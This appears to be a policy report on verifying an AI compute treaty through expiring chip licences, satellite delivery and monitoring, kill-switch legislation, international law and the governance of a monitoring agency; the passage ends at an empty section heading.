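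A licence could expire after a set amount of work or a set time. O'Gara and colleagues mainly discuss licences for a set amount of work, and one proposal they cite would count clock cycles, the regular ticks that pace a chip's calculations. An H100 running continuously at its usual training speed performs about 4.8 × 10²⁰ operations in 14 days. If it ran half the time, it would take 28 days to use up a licence for that many operations.

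Work limits don't need a trustworthy clock, but they could let owners hoard licences. If the issuer sent a new licence every week regardless of use, an owner could leave chips idle, save the licences and run the chips for months after deliveries stopped. The issuer could prevent this by requiring a signed meter reading before each renewal. An expiry date would also prevent it, but the chip would then need a clock that its owner couldn't set back or stop.

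*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) describes a RAND scheme in which an unlicensed chip falls back to 1% of its normal performance. That slowdown would ruin most businesses, but 100,000 H100s at 1% speed are equivalent to 1,000 at full speed, enough to reach the draft treaty's training ceiling in about a month. To enforce a strict training limit, a large site's chips would have to stop completely.

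### Sending licences by satellite

Nobody appears to have proposed a satellite service for this purpose, so this is a thought experiment. Suppose a treaty covers a million chips, and each licence takes up 200 bytes, with 64 for the signature and the rest for the numbers and limits. The full set of licences would be 200 megabytes, or 1.6 billion bits, which a satellite broadcasting at 1 Mbit/s could send in about 27 minutes. Sending licences for the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips would take about nine hours.

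Quantum-resistant signatures would make each licence roughly 2,600 bytes and lengthen the million-chip broadcast to just under six hours, which is still manageable. The delay of a satellite link hardly matters for a licence that lasts days.

The chip's design could matter much more. Ansari describes a proposal by the researcher James Petrie to scatter thousands of small security blocks across a chip, each checking licences and controlling a piece of essential circuitry. If 10,000 blocks each needed their own 64-byte signature, the licences for one chip would take up 640 kilobytes. Sending the licences for a million chips would take 59 days at 1 Mbit/s, or 14 hours at 100 Mbit/s.

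Petrie's blocks also generate random numbers, presumably so that the issuer has to sign a fresh number each time and the owner can't reuse an old licence. In that case a one-way broadcast wouldn't be enough, because the chips would also have to send messages.

Either way, the site would need a rooftop dish and a server inside to give each chip its own licence. The server wouldn't have to be trustworthy, because it couldn't forge a signature and withholding licences would stop the owner's own chips.

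Licences don't have to be secret either, because each works on only one chip. The issuer could post them on a website, send them by fibre, or have a courier carry all 200 megabytes on a memory stick. Chip owners will also want to receive licences, whereas they may want to block reports of violations, so the case for satellites is much weaker here than for monitoring.

Delivering licences by satellite would provide a backup if a third country or a saboteur cut the site's cables. It could also suit a data centre that keeps its computers off the internet for security, because a receive-only dish lets licences in without creating a way to send the company's models out. Staff could instead carry licences in on a memory stick, but they would have to do this for every renewal.

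### How long should a licence last?

Licence length determines both how long a compliant site can keep running without renewals and how long a violator can run after renewals stop. Suppose a licence lasts 14 days and every site renews it after seven. A compliant site always has at least seven days left, so it can run through a seven-day outage. If the issuer cuts off a violator just after a renewal, the violator can run for another 14 days. If the cutoff comes at a random point in the renewal cycle, the violator can run for another 10.5 days on average.

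The table assumes every site renews halfway through. The last column shows how much computing 10,000 H100s could do after their final renewal, at 4 × 10¹⁴ operations per second each.

| Licence length | Outage an honest site can always survive | Longest a violator can keep running | Operations by 10,000 H100s in that time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 30 minutes | 1 hour | 1.4 × 10²² |
| 1 day | 12 hours | 1 day | 3.5 × 10²³ |
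| 14 days | 7 days | 14 days | 4.8 × 10²⁴ |
| 90 days | 45 days | 90 days | 3.1 × 10²⁵ |

One-hour licences would be too risky if satellites were the only way to deliver them. The two-and-a-half-hour Starlink failure of July 2025 would have stopped every chip that depended on it. One-day licences would have lasted through that failure. A 14-day licence would be safer against longer outages, but it would let a site with 10,000 chips perform nearly five times as many operations as the draft treaty allows for one model.

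Renewing halfway through is not the best arrangement, though. The general rule is:

Licence length = outage to survive + time between renewals

An eight-day licence renewed daily allows for the same seven-day outage as a 14-day licence renewed weekly, but a violator can run for at most eight days instead of 14. Daily renewal requires seven times as many deliveries, which is manageable when a million licences take 27 minutes to send. Renewing even more often gains little, because a violator can still run for the seven days allowed for outages.

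Under a ceiling of 10²⁴ operations, even a three-day licence is slightly too long for a site with 10,000 chips, and a site with 100,000 chips could reach the ceiling in seven hours. Licences short enough to prevent that would leave almost no margin for faults. Under a ceiling of 10²⁷, the larger site would need 289 days, so an eight-day licence would be easily short enough.

These figures also leave out the time before anyone notices a violation. If a verifier took three months to find one, the violator would already have used the licensed chips for three months, and cutting the last six days would make little difference. Requiring owners to justify each renewal would help more, since the issuer could refuse before it had proof. But that would shift the burden onto honest owners, who might lose the use of their chips because of late paperwork.

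### Attacks on delivery

Someone near the receiver can jam a satellite signal fairly easily. A jammer 10 km from the dish is about 3,600 times closer than a geostationary satellite, so at equal power its signal would arrive about 13 million times stronger. Even if the dish weakened signals from the jammer's direction by a factor of 10,000, the jammer would need less than a thousandth of the satellite's effective power to match the satellite's signal.

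Jamming could block licences but not create them, so a violator would gain nothing by jamming its own site. A saboteur trying to shut down someone else's site would have to block the signal for at least a week, and the owner could meanwhile fetch the licences by fibre. If attackers disabled a licence network's modems, as they did Viasat's in 2022, sites would have several days to replace the equipment or find another route.

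Several countries can also destroy satellites. In November 2021, Russia hit one of its own with a missile, leaving more than 1,500 pieces of debris large enough to track. Destroying one satellite in a constellation of thousands would have little effect on delivery, but a system that relied on a single geostationary satellite would need a backup. Either attack would be obvious, and delivery by courier would still be possible.

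A state with a secret stock of chips that run without licences might still want to interrupt everyone else's licences, because its own chips would keep running while its rivals' stopped. This is a reason never to make satellites the only way to deliver licences.

### Mistakes and stolen keys

A failure at the licence issuer could be more disruptive than any jammer. If a million chips held 14-day licences, renewed weekly and spread evenly through the week, and the issuer's software failed beyond repair, chips would begin to stop after seven days. About 143,000 would then stop each day until none were running. Extra satellites or cables wouldn't help, because there would be no new licences to deliver.

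Small faults in the chips would be more common. O'Gara and colleagues warn that even rare false alerts could disrupt a cluster of thousands of chips. If each chip had a one-in-100,000 chance of wrongly rejecting a valid licence at each renewal, a site with 100,000 chips would have a 63% chance of at least one failure per renewal. With weekly renewals, it would lose about 52 chips a year. Replacing them is cheap for a site that size, but a training run may pause whenever one fails. Daily renewals would cause seven times as many failures if the risk per renewal stayed the same.

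Theft of the issuer's private key would be worse, because the thief could sign unlimited licences for any chip that accepts signatures from that key. The issuer couldn't replace the matching public key on chips already sold, since it sits in memory that nobody can rewrite. A thief might also be able to shut down other people's chips by sending each a tiny licence with an enormous serial number, which would make the chip reject every genuine licence as out of date. Designers could prevent that by making chips reject large jumps in the serial number.

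Splitting the key among several parties would probably protect it better than putting it on a satellite, as with a treaty's other joint keys. It would also prevent any one government from issuing licences alone. Ansari rates this kind of shared control as speculative because there is no prototype and designers still have to decide what happens when a signatory doesn't respond.

### Tampering and older chips

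A chip's owner can also attack the chip. The owner might try to make the meter count too slowly, or bypass the circuit that stops the chip. Reading the stored key wouldn't help, because it is public. This is an advantage over location checks, which fail if the owner extracts the chip's private key. The licensing system has to stop the owner from altering the chip, but it has fewer secrets to protect. (Signed meter readings would bring back the need for a secret key.)

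Ansari compares two ways of making alteration harder. The first is Petrie's scattered blocks, which would force an attacker to defeat many circuits. 10,000 of them would use only about 0.5% of an H100's transistors, but they would be spread across the chip with no single barrier around them. The second is one supervising processor in a sealed enclosure that reacts to intrusion. A single processor is easier to protect, but an attacker who defeats it defeats the whole system.

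O'Gara and colleagues note that most research on protecting hardware from its owner has dealt with smart cards and other low-power devices. AI chips draw hundreds of watts, so a sealed enclosure would have to release a lot of heat. The enclosure could also prevent staff from repairing faulty equipment.

Older chips are even harder to control, since a violator could use them without tampering with anything. Ansari cites an estimate that leading chip companies would need 18 months to four years to develop secure controls of this sort, and that it would take another four years to get enough of the new chips into use. If work started now, enough would be in use between mid-2032 and the end of 2034. A thousand H100s, about 0.005% of today's frontier chips, could reach the draft treaty's ceiling in a month, and none of them needs a licence.

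A software update might add weaker licensing to some existing chips. The H100 already checks the signature on its internal software and counts its operations. But Ansari points out that engineers designed those counters to find faults, not to resist tampering by an owner, and an owner could decline the update. The update could work for a cloud company that wants to prove its compliance. For a hostile state, licensing would also require a register of old chips, inspections and a plan to retire those chips.

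### The dispute over kill switches

American lawmakers are considering off switches mainly as a way to enforce export controls. In *Conditional Export Controls on AI Chips*, Burga proposes rewarding chipmakers for adding security features instead of requiring the features. Companies in certain countries could buy only 200 H100-equivalents a year without a US licence, but up to 1,700 if the chips had approved features, which might include renewable operating licences. Burga designed this around export rules from January 2025, which the Trump administration later said it would rescind.

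Burga advises against using such features to justify sales to China or Russia, because a determined state might get round them. That is sensible advice for export policy, but the same risk is a problem for an AI treaty, because China would be one of the main countries whose chips the licences had to control.

The Chip Security Act would require location checks on exported AI chips. *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (Huizenga, 2026), the version offered for the annual defence bill, states that nothing in it directs the Commerce Secretary to require mechanisms, such as a kill switch, that may hinder a chip's "capability or functionality". Eastland reports that the Act changed little in the final negotiations, so this wording has probably survived.

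Supporters have overstated what the clause does. CAIS Action Fund says that the Act "explicitly forbids" kill switches, and FDD Action's *Action Alert* (2026) says that a similar clause in the March version "ensures" that the required mechanisms do not affect how chips function. But a law that doesn't direct an official to do something doesn't necessarily forbid it. Huizenga's text also preserves the Secretary's other export-control powers and allows "enhanced" security mechanisms after a later study. A future Secretary could argue that one of those powers covers an off switch, though chipmakers would have a good case that Congress meant to rule that out.

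The text of the Chip Security Act has become more cautious. According to the Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *Congress Proposed Chip Security Act Threatens to Create New Cyber Vulnerabilities*, an earlier version told the Commerce Department to study whether chips needed further mechanisms, including ones to slow them down or switch them off. Huizenga's version also exempts chips inside the United States. That exemption makes sense for catching smugglers, but China would be very unlikely to accept it as a model for a treaty that limited both countries.

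Infobae notes that the present Act would show where chips are but couldn't disable those that turned up in the wrong country. Representative Bill Foster, a co-sponsor of the Act, plans to introduce a bill in 2027 that would require a licence to operate an advanced AI chip, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Rep. Foster Chip-Tracking Mandates Were Feasible, Report Says* (2026). A chip would have to verify its licence before it could connect. Reuters' *US lawmaker targets Nvidia chip smuggling* reported in May 2025 that Foster wanted to stop unlicensed chips from starting up.

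The strength of Foster's scheme would depend on how often chips had to renew their licences. If a chip checked its licence only when it started up or connected, a smuggler could leave it running for months. A meter and an expiry limit would prevent that but would probably require new hardware.

Nvidia opposes off switches of any kind. In August 2025 its chief security officer wrote that backdoors and kill switches "would be a gift to hackers", as Freedom Bunker's *He Wants This To Go Fast* (2026) recounts. The company has become more willing to track chips, though knowing where a chip is doesn't give anyone the power to stop it. On 30 November 2026 Nvidia said it would require some overseas cloud providers to use its location tool, according to CBS News' *Nvidia expands chip export controls and tracking as Jensen Huang faces lawmakers*.

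CAIS Action Fund makes the same distinction in defending the Chip Security Act. It says that location-check software couldn't alter a chip's performance, so a smuggled chip would keep working. It also rejects comparisons with the Clipper Chip, a 1990s encryption device that gave the US government a way to read private messages. It argues that location checks need no new hardware and can't read the owner's data.

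Those replies are convincing for location checks but only partly apply to Foster's plan. A licensing system wouldn't need to read anyone's data either, which is its most important privacy difference from the Clipper Chip. But its purpose would be to stop chips from working, and a secure version would need new hardware. O'Gara and colleagues accept that central control over chips would attract attackers and that governments could abuse it.

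Nvidia's warning applies most strongly to chips that obey a remote stop command, because a hacker who learned to send the command could shut down a data centre at once. With offline licensing, a hacker would have to block every renewal route for days, steal the signing key, or break into the issuer. Chips that needed several signatures and refused suspicious licences would be harder to attack, but a flaw common to millions of chips could still be disastrous.

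Better security wouldn't remove the political objection. Ansari thinks many states would refuse to give a foreign authority the power to disable their computers, and so rates remote disablement as politically speculative. A government that relied on AI for its hospitals or army would have to trust the issuer to keep renewing licences during a crisis, when the issuer might have most reason to stop. Worried buyers might choose Chinese chips without the feature, and each sale would add to the computing power that licences couldn't control.

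## Does international law allow satellites to monitor or control another country's data centres?

International law lets a state photograph another country's data centres from orbit without that country's permission. A dish that transmits from a data centre to a satellite needs a licence from the country where it is located. No treaty deals specifically with switching off exported chips from abroad, so whether a shutdown is lawful depends largely on who agreed to it and how it works.

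### Observing from orbit

The basic text is the Outer Space Treaty, in force since October 1967 (United Nations, 2002). Article I makes outer space free for all states to use, in accordance with international law. Article II says that no state can claim sovereignty over any of it. A country therefore has no right to refuse passage to a satellite overhead. Aircraft are different because the 1944 Chicago Convention gives each state complete sovereignty over its airspace.

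The Outer Space Treaty doesn't mention photography. In 1962 the Soviet Union proposed a ban on using satellites to gather intelligence, but dropped the demand the following year, by which time it had its own photographic satellites. States have spied on each other from orbit ever since, and lawyers generally treat the practice as lawful.

Three other articles of the Outer Space Treaty make states responsible for satellites. Under Article VI, states are responsible for what their companies do in space and must authorise and continually supervise them. If a British company such as SatVu takes thermal images of a Chinese data centre, China can complain to the British government, which can also restrict what the company photographs or sells. Article VIII gives the state that registers a satellite jurisdiction and control over it while it is in space. Article VII makes the launching states liable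 for damage the satellite causes on Earth.

Article VIII covers the satellite and any crew, but not the things the satellite observes or communicates with. Registering a satellite gives a state no authority over a data centre below it, just as registering a ship gives a state no authority over the coast.

Article IX requires states to act with "due regard" for one another's interests. According to Minval Politika's *Иран и Россия посчитали деятельность Starlink незаконной*, Russia used this kind of argument against Starlink at a UN meeting in Vienna in early 2026, saying that such a large private network was unlikely to serve the long-term sustainability of space. A government could try the same argument against satellites that watch its data centres, but it would probably fail. The duty is vague, and its only procedure is consultation about activities that might interfere with other countries'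 use of space, which pointing a camera at the ground doesn't do.

### The 1986 remote-sensing principles

The UN General Assembly adopted 15 principles on remote sensing in December 1986. They do not give states a right to refuse permission for others to photograph their territory or pass on the pictures, although some states had wanted one.

Under Principle XII, an observed state should have access to images of its territory as soon as they exist, on the same terms as anyone else and at a reasonable cost. Principle IV also prohibits remote sensing that harms the observed state's legitimate rights and interests.

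These principles would do little to help China obtain American spy satellite images of its data centres. General Assembly resolutions of this kind don't bind states, although some lawyers think parts of this one have become customary law, which is binding. The principles also define remote sensing narrowly, as observation for managing natural resources, improving land use or protecting the environment, so they don't cover a military satellite used to count cooling towers. They do cover a Landsat image of farmland turning into a building site, even if an analyst later uses it to look for data centres, but Landsat images are free to everyone anyway.

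An AI treaty could go further and require each side to share the images behind any accusation. That would help the accused state show that a suspected data centre was, for example, a cotton mill, but governments would resist sharing images that revealed how good their cameras were.

### How arms-control treaties protected satellites

States are free to observe data centres from space, but without a treaty, no state has to keep its own facilities visible. It may put a roof over its cooling towers or build its substation indoors. In the American–Soviet arms agreements of 1972, each side agreed not to interfere with the other's national technical means, which ruled out blinding or jamming the satellites that checked the agreements. Each also agreed not to use deliberate concealment that would impede verification.

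The second promise exempted existing construction practices, and the two sides argued about where ordinary building work ended and concealment began. The Soviet Union complained about shelters that American crews had put over missile silos during construction. The United States said the shelters kept out the weather, though it later made them smaller. The same argument could easily arise over data centres. Substations in China and the United Arab Emirates are often indoors already, so a similar exception would let them stay there. If verifiers wanted to count transformers or fans, the treaty would have to require this equipment to remain in view.

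Later treaties required states to help with satellite monitoring. Under the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles, the United States could ask the Soviet Union to expose the longer-range mobile missiles at a chosen base, to check that no banned ones were among them. The Soviet Union had six hours to open the roofs of the launcher shelters and bring the missiles out. The missiles had to stay in the open until 12 hours after the request, and each side could make six requests a year.

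*Inspections without Inspectors* (Morić and Korda, 2025) proposes building a whole agreement out of such measures. At the time, New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian nuclear arsenals, was about to expire, and Russia opposed intrusive inspections. Morić and Korda would keep the treaty's limits, resume data exchanges and replace inspections with "cooperative technical means". A country might open its silo doors as a satellite passed, or paint codes on its bombers and mobile launchers so that analysts could tell them apart. It could even uncover the warhead-carrying parts of its missiles. A satellite couldn't tell real warheads from decoys, so the count would give only an upper limit on the number of real warheads.

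The agreement wouldn't have to be a binding treaty. Morić and Korda point to SALT II, a 1979 agreement that the US Senate never ratified. The United States and the Soviet Union still observed it until 1986, relying on satellites and other intelligence to check compliance. Morić and Korda argue that an informal arrangement might also attract countries such as China. They accept that some uncertainty would remain, but think an agreement without inspections would be easier to negotiate.

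The arms-control practice of opening missile silos to satellite view would transfer only partly to AI. An open silo reveals the missile that the treaty limits, whereas opening the roof of a data centre would mostly reveal cabinets and ducts. Measuring heat would work better. A treaty could oblige operators to run their halls at agreed loads on chosen nights, which would provide the calibration that thermal images of data centres lack. A state could also agree to keep a closed site's cooling equipment uncovered, so that any fan that warmed up would be visible.

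### Who licenses a satellite terminal?

A satellite that exchanges messages with a data centre needs a terminal on the ground. The International Telecommunication Union (ITU), the UN agency that manages radio frequencies and satellite orbits, has rules about these terminals. Its Radio Regulations are a binding treaty.

Article 18 of the regulations says that no private person or company may operate a transmitting station without a licence from the government responsible for it. ITU Resolution 22 applies this to satellite terminals, which may operate in a country only if that country authorises them. It also requires the government that registered the satellite system's frequencies with the ITU, called the "notifying administration", to limit use to authorised terminals as far as practicable, and to help when another country reports violations.

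These ITU rules apply to terminals that transmit. They don't cover receive-only dishes, which could deliver operating licences to chips, but the host country can still ban such dishes under its own law. A chip that has to answer a challenge or report its activity needs a transmitter, so the ITU rules would cover most of the monitoring a satellite link might do.

A host government could also withdraw its permission after licensing a verifier's terminals. The ITU's constitution lets members suspend international telecommunications services if they notify the other members. An AI treaty would therefore need a specific promise from host governments to license the terminals and leave them connected.

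### Starlink in Iran

A dispute between Iran and the governments behind Starlink has tested how well the rules work when a satellite's backers don't want to follow them. In September 2022 Iranian authorities detected Starlink terminals that smugglers had apparently brought into the country. *Global Fight Over Who Governs Communications Satellites Heats Up* (Rennó Nunes and Teixeira, 2025) reports that Iran complained to the US communications regulator and several UN bodies. In 2023 it took the case to the ITU's Radio Regulations Board. The board's 12 elected members consider appeals in disputes over the regulations (Business News This Week, *ITU elects members of ITU Council and Radio Regulations Board*, 2026).

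Norway is the notifying administration for the frequency filings at issue, so Iran's complaint was mainly against Norway rather than the United States, where SpaceX is based. Norway and the United States replied that Starlink did not sell or activate terminals in Iran, that its contracts forbade their use there, and that checking every terminal's location was not feasible. Starlink had disabled the terminals that Iran identified. The Board's findings appear in ITU's *Provision of Starlink satellite services in the territory of the Islamic Republic*.

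The Board rejected these defences, deciding that terms of service were not enough and that Norway's duty to act did not depend on Iran finding each terminal first. It had evidence that action was practicable, because users who connected from Iran received a warning in English and Persian, so the system could evidently detect their location. The Board later pointed to the more than 2,500 terminals that Starlink had disabled elsewhere, evidently the ones near the scam centres in Myanmar.

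Norway had a better argument about remote shutdown, which was that nothing in the regulations explicitly required it to make an operator disable terminals. The Board conceded in 2025 that the requirement was only "implied" by Resolution 22. That affects how far Norway must go to stop the transmissions, but it doesn't suggest that the terminals were legal. The Board's reading is also more sensible, because a duty to cooperate would mean little if the operator could refuse to use the one tool that works.

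In March 2026 the Board found that Norway had broken its obligations, but decided that it had no authority to suspend Starlink's frequencies as a penalty. The United States argued that the Board had already exceeded its mandate. At the next meeting, which ended on 3 July, Iran asked again for a suspension, and the Board repeated that it couldn't order one. According to ITU, neither Norway nor the United States was replying by then.

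Both sides have political reasons for their positions. ASL19's *Countering Misinformation* (2026) recounts that Iran's representative told the ITU in January 2026 that "terrorist groups" had used Starlink to coordinate sabotage during protests. Former officials told Reuters that the Biden and Trump administrations each asked SpaceX to provide service in Iran, and the Trump administration hoped it would help anti-government protesters, according to The Straits Times' *US has for years asked Musk to alter Starlink service in Ukraine*. By contrast, de Selding (2026) reported that Uganda got illegal terminals switched off in 24 hours. SpaceX was presumably just as able to disable terminals in Iran.

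Iran continued to press Norway in October 2026, when it summoned the Norwegian ambassador and handed him a note of protest, according to Tehran Times' *Iran protests Norway's inaction over unauthorized Starlink operations*. Iranian security forces have also seized some of the roughly 50,000 smuggled terminals thought to be in the country and arrested people they accuse of spying, according to 24 Chasa's *Иран се гневи на Норвегия заради "Старлинк"*. In Tehran Times' *Iran develops countermeasures against Starlink*, an Iranian official says jamming and other measures disrupted about 80% of Starlink traffic during unrest in December. That is Iran's own figure, and the government has an interest in discouraging users.

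Iran's difficulty in finding every terminal offers little reassurance to a verifier. The terminals there are hard to find because they are small and portable and the country is large. But a host government would already know the address of a declared data centre, so police could find a terminal on or near the building and remove it within hours.

The rules may change in 2027, when the ITU's next World Radiocommunication Conference will revise the Radio Regulations. Its agenda includes unauthorised satellite operations, an item that Rennó Nunes and Teixeira trace to pressure from Iran and Russia. If the conference requires operators to block terminals wherever a government objects, dissidents would lose a way to get around censorship, and a monitoring network without the host country's consent would lose its link without anyone having to go to the site to disconnect it.

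### Export rules and their reach

A state's power to make rules about things abroad is wider than its power to enforce them there. In the *Lotus* case of 1927, the Permanent Court of International Justice held that a state may not exercise its power on another's territory unless a rule permits it. The court gave states much more freedom to act within their own territory when applying their laws to events abroad.

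American export controls apply to foreign companies that resell American chips, on the principle that "the law follows the goods" (official guidance quoted by Avellar and Grunewald). They can also cover chips made abroad with American technology, which matters because factories in Taiwan make most of Nvidia's chips. The Commerce Department can fine a foreign reseller on its own authority. But to put someone abroad on trial, the United States usually needs the country where they are to extradite them, and it needs that country's cooperation to inspect company records or buildings there.

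Governments have disputed how far a country's laws apply to goods and technology it has exported. In 1982 the Reagan administration tried to stop European companies from supplying equipment based on American technology for a Soviet gas pipeline. The European Community protested that goods and technology have no nationality, and Britain ordered some companies to honour their contracts with the Soviet Union. The United States lifted the restrictions that November. Since 2021, China has had rules that let it forbid companies from complying with foreign laws it considers unjustified, so a company in China could be penalised whichever government it obeyed.

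A condition attached before the sale is easier to defend because the buyer can refuse the chips. Avellar and Grunewald describe location checks and audits that the Commerce Department could impose this way. Some foreign data centres approved in advance to receive American chips already have to keep inventories and report twice a year. Requiring new chips to carry expiring licences would be a stricter condition of the same kind. Adding such licences to chips that customers already own would be harder to justify, particularly if an update installed them without the customers' knowledge.

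### Would remote shutdown be legal?

The law may treat a stop command sent from abroad differently from refusing to renew a licence that chips need to keep running. A command acts on a machine in another country, whereas declining to renew is more like refusing to sell spare parts, and states generally may refuse to trade. The comparison is imperfect because the licence issuer knows exactly when the chips will stop and may have insisted that they be designed that way. No international court appears to have ruled on either method.

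The customary rule against intervention forbids a state to coerce another over matters the other is free to decide, such as its economic system or foreign policy. The International Court of Justice applied the rule in 1986 in Nicaragua's case against the United States. It found that arming rebels was unlawful intervention, but that cutting aid and imposing a trade embargo were not, although the embargo did break a treaty of friendship and commerce between the two countries. The judgment is fairly good support for a state that stops renewing licences, provided no trade agreement forbids it. It is weaker support if the aim is to force a change of government, or if the chips run hospitals and people die when they stop. Extreme effects could raise the question of whether the shutdown was a use of force, which the UN Charter forbids.

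A hidden stop command would be much harder to defend. Governments disagree about whether hacking a computer abroad is unlawful in itself. France said in 2019 that penetrating its computer systems can violate its sovereignty. Britain said in 2018 that it saw no separate rule against violating sovereignty in this way, though coercive cyber operations could still be unlawful intervention. Many countries also make it a crime to disrupt a computer without authority, so an engineer who sent the command might be arrested when travelling.

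The host state's consent removes most of these problems. The state could accept remote shutdown in a treaty that specifies who may order it, on what evidence and for how long. But states can leave treaties, and the Outer Space Treaty, for example, allows withdrawal on one year's notice. If a state left an AI treaty, its chips would still stop when their licences ran out, even though it no longer consented. Negotiators would have to decide in advance whether the issuer must keep renewing licences for chips already there.

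The chips' owner can also consent by contract. In 2022 Russian troops stole farm machinery from a dealer in the occupied Ukrainian city of Melitopol. The machines turned up in Chechnya, but they were useless because someone had locked them remotely. Few people would call that an attack on Russia's sovereignty, since the rightful owner wanted the machines off. A company that leased out its chips instead of selling them would likewise still be their owner if it shut them off. But a contract binds only its parties, so the host government could still prohibit remote shutdown on its territory, and a court there could refuse to enforce a clause allowing it.

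If a state breaks an AI treaty, the injured states may also be able to justify suspending its chips' licences as a countermeasure. A countermeasure is an act that would normally be unlawful, but that international law allows a state to take to make another state resume its obligations. It has to be proportionate and, where possible, reversible. Suspending licences is easy to reverse, because the chips can start again when the licences resume, but stopping every chip in a country over one undeclared site would probably be disproportionate.

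### Four states and one data centre

A satellite registered in state A could check the location of chips designed in the United States, owned by a company from state B and installed in a data centre in state C. Each of the four countries would have authority over part of the arrangement.

| State | What it may regulate | What it can't do without help |
|---|---|---|
| A, which registered the satellite | The satellite and, usually, the company that operates it | Enter the data centre or authorise its terminal |
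| B, the owner's home | The company's conduct, including abroad | Inspect the building |
| C, the host | The building, its electricity, its staff and the terminal | Control the satellite, or make anyone renew a licence |
| United States | The chips' export and resale, and conditions attached to them | Send inspectors or seize the chips |

A fifth state might be involved, because the government that files a satellite system's frequencies with the ITU can be different from the one that registers the satellites.

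The check is lawful if C has licensed the terminal and the company has either agreed to take part or accepted the check as a condition of export. If C refuses the licence, A's registration of the satellite doesn't make the check lawful. The United States could treat the missing replies as a breach of the export conditions, fine the company and block its future purchases. B could then forbid its company to pay the fine, or C could forbid it to hand over records, and the dispute would be much like the one over the Soviet pipeline.

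If the chips also needed licences, the United States could refuse to renew them. C could not compel renewal, though it could retaliate or argue in court that the shutdown broke a trade agreement. If the satellite delivered the licences, A could also order the operator to stop carrying them. Chips with no other way to renew would then shut down, even though A had not designed them, did not own them and did not host them.

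## Who would hold authority over such a network?

Each state would probably keep control of its own satellites and its own judgments about cheating, because the major powers have refused to hand over either. An international body could still collect reports from chips, compare images and arrange inspections. Private companies could supply images and communication links, but their owners and governments have cut off customers during wars.

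### Four ways to divide the work

Somebody has to choose what the satellites look at, have access to the raw data, decide whether a state has broken the rules, hold any cryptographic keys and answer for mistakes. The table shows who would probably do each job under four arrangements.

| | Chooses targets | Sees raw data | Declares a breach | Holds keys | Answers for mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
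| Each state uses its own satellites | Each state | That state alone | Each state, for itself | Each state has its own | The government, mainly to its own citizens |
| One state acts through export rules | Its regulators | Regulators and perhaps chipmakers | The same regulators | Regulators or chipmakers | That state's courts |
| Private operators work under contract | The customer, within limits set by the operator's government | Operator and customer | The customer | Whoever the contract names | The operator, up to the contract's limit |
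| An international body runs the network | Staff, under agreed rules | Staff, or every member | A council of states | Several members, each with a share | The body, if the treaty creates an appeal |

A state that uses its own satellites can act quickly and keep its methods secret, but other countries have to trust its interpretation of the images. In February 2003 the US Secretary of State, Colin Powell, showed the UN Security Council satellite images of an Iraqi site that he said had held chemical weapons. Nine days later Hans Blix, the chief UN weapons inspector, told the Council that the activity in the images could have been routine. Blix had no say in how the United States acted on its interpretation. It invaded the following month and found no active chemical weapons programme.

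Export rules concentrate authority even more, since under the Chip Security Act the Commerce Department would both write the rules on chip location and enforce them abroad. A company that wants to buy the chips may accept this, but a rival government has little reason to.

### Why the 1978 proposal failed

France proposed an international satellite monitoring agency at the UN in May 1978. Its memorandum described a specialised UN agency, open to every member state, that would check compliance with arms agreements and investigate disputes. The agency would begin by interpreting pictures from countries with satellites, then build stations to receive those satellites' data directly, and finally get its own satellites.

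The agency would have needed the consent of any state it investigated, although the Security Council could also have ordered an investigation. An arbitration committee would have settled disputes that states could not resolve in other ways.

Most governments supported the idea of an international satellite monitoring agency. The General Assembly voted 121 to 0 for a preliminary study, with the United States and the Soviet bloc accounting for the 18 abstentions, according to Dorn's *Peacekeeping Satellites* (1987). In the United Nations' *Study on the implications of establishing an international satellite monitoring agency* (1981), UN experts found nothing in international law to prevent one. The Assembly voted 126 to 9 to continue in 1982, but the Soviet Union was now against and the United States abstained. Dorn wrote in 1987 that the Assembly had not formally considered the proposal since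 1983.

The only two countries with the necessary satellites did not want to share them, and no majority could make them. The Soviet Union objected that the agency would monitor states without any link to actual disarmament. The United States set out its reasons in a reply that the United Nations published in 1979:

- Members would have to agree on targets and verdicts. Consensus would lead to paralysis, and many states would not accept a vote on a matter of national security.
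- The agency's verdicts would sometimes differ from those of governments with better intelligence, which would weaken public confidence in arms control.
- Members would include states outside a given treaty. Giving them all the data would be risky, and restricting access would be hard to agree on and probably impossible to enforce.
- The agency would have to choose satellites before it knew which agreements they were for, and its overall cost might equal the UN's entire budget.

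The cost argument is much weaker now. The UN's budget was then roughly $500 million a year, while monthly commercial images of all 96 sites in Epoch AI's database would cost about $3.5 million. An AI agency would also know what it was looking for. But its members could still disagree about verdicts and access to data, and if it used commercial images, it would depend on the companies that sell them.

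### How the nuclear bodies handle evidence

An international body can use satellite images without owning satellites, as the IAEA does. According to its *Information collection and evaluation*, the agency compares the images with states' declarations and its inspectors' findings, and raises any inconsistency with the state concerned. Governments may also volunteer intelligence, which the agency checks against other sources and says is a very small part of its information.

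Satellite images matter most where inspectors can't go. *Completing the picture* (Quevenco, 2016) describes how analysts at the International Atomic Energy Agency use them to follow North Korea's nuclear sites and keep an inspection plan ready in case the country lets inspectors return. After the Fukushima accident in 2011, the agency obtained 157 commercial images of Japan in under three months, 130 of them donated. Suppliers would be less likely to donate images that might embarrass their own governments.

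In 1993 the United States showed the IAEA's governing board satellite photographs of two suspected nuclear waste sites in North Korea. When the agency demanded access to the sites, North Korea refused and announced that it would leave the Non-Proliferation Treaty. The photographs gave inspectors a good reason to ask for access, but because they came from the United States, North Korea could claim that the agency was working for American intelligence.

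The International Atomic Energy Agency's board does vote on breaches, despite the American prediction that states would not accept this. In June 2025 it found Iran in breach of its obligations by 19 votes to 3, with 11 abstentions. Russia and China voted against, and Israel attacked Iran the next day. The board couldn't make the major powers agree with its finding or control what states did next.

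The organisation set up for the nuclear test-ban treaty makes its raw data and analysis available to all member states, and each state decides for itself whether an event was a nuclear test. Its sensors monitor for underground, underwater and atmospheric explosions and sample the air for radioactive particles. The network detected all six of North Korea's declared tests between 2006 and 2017, even though the treaty has not entered into force.

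This model would work well for chip reports and low-resolution images. It would work less well for sharp images, because a 30-centimetre image of a data centre shows every transformer and so reveals far more about where a country is vulnerable than a seismograph recording does.

### Who can withhold the pictures?

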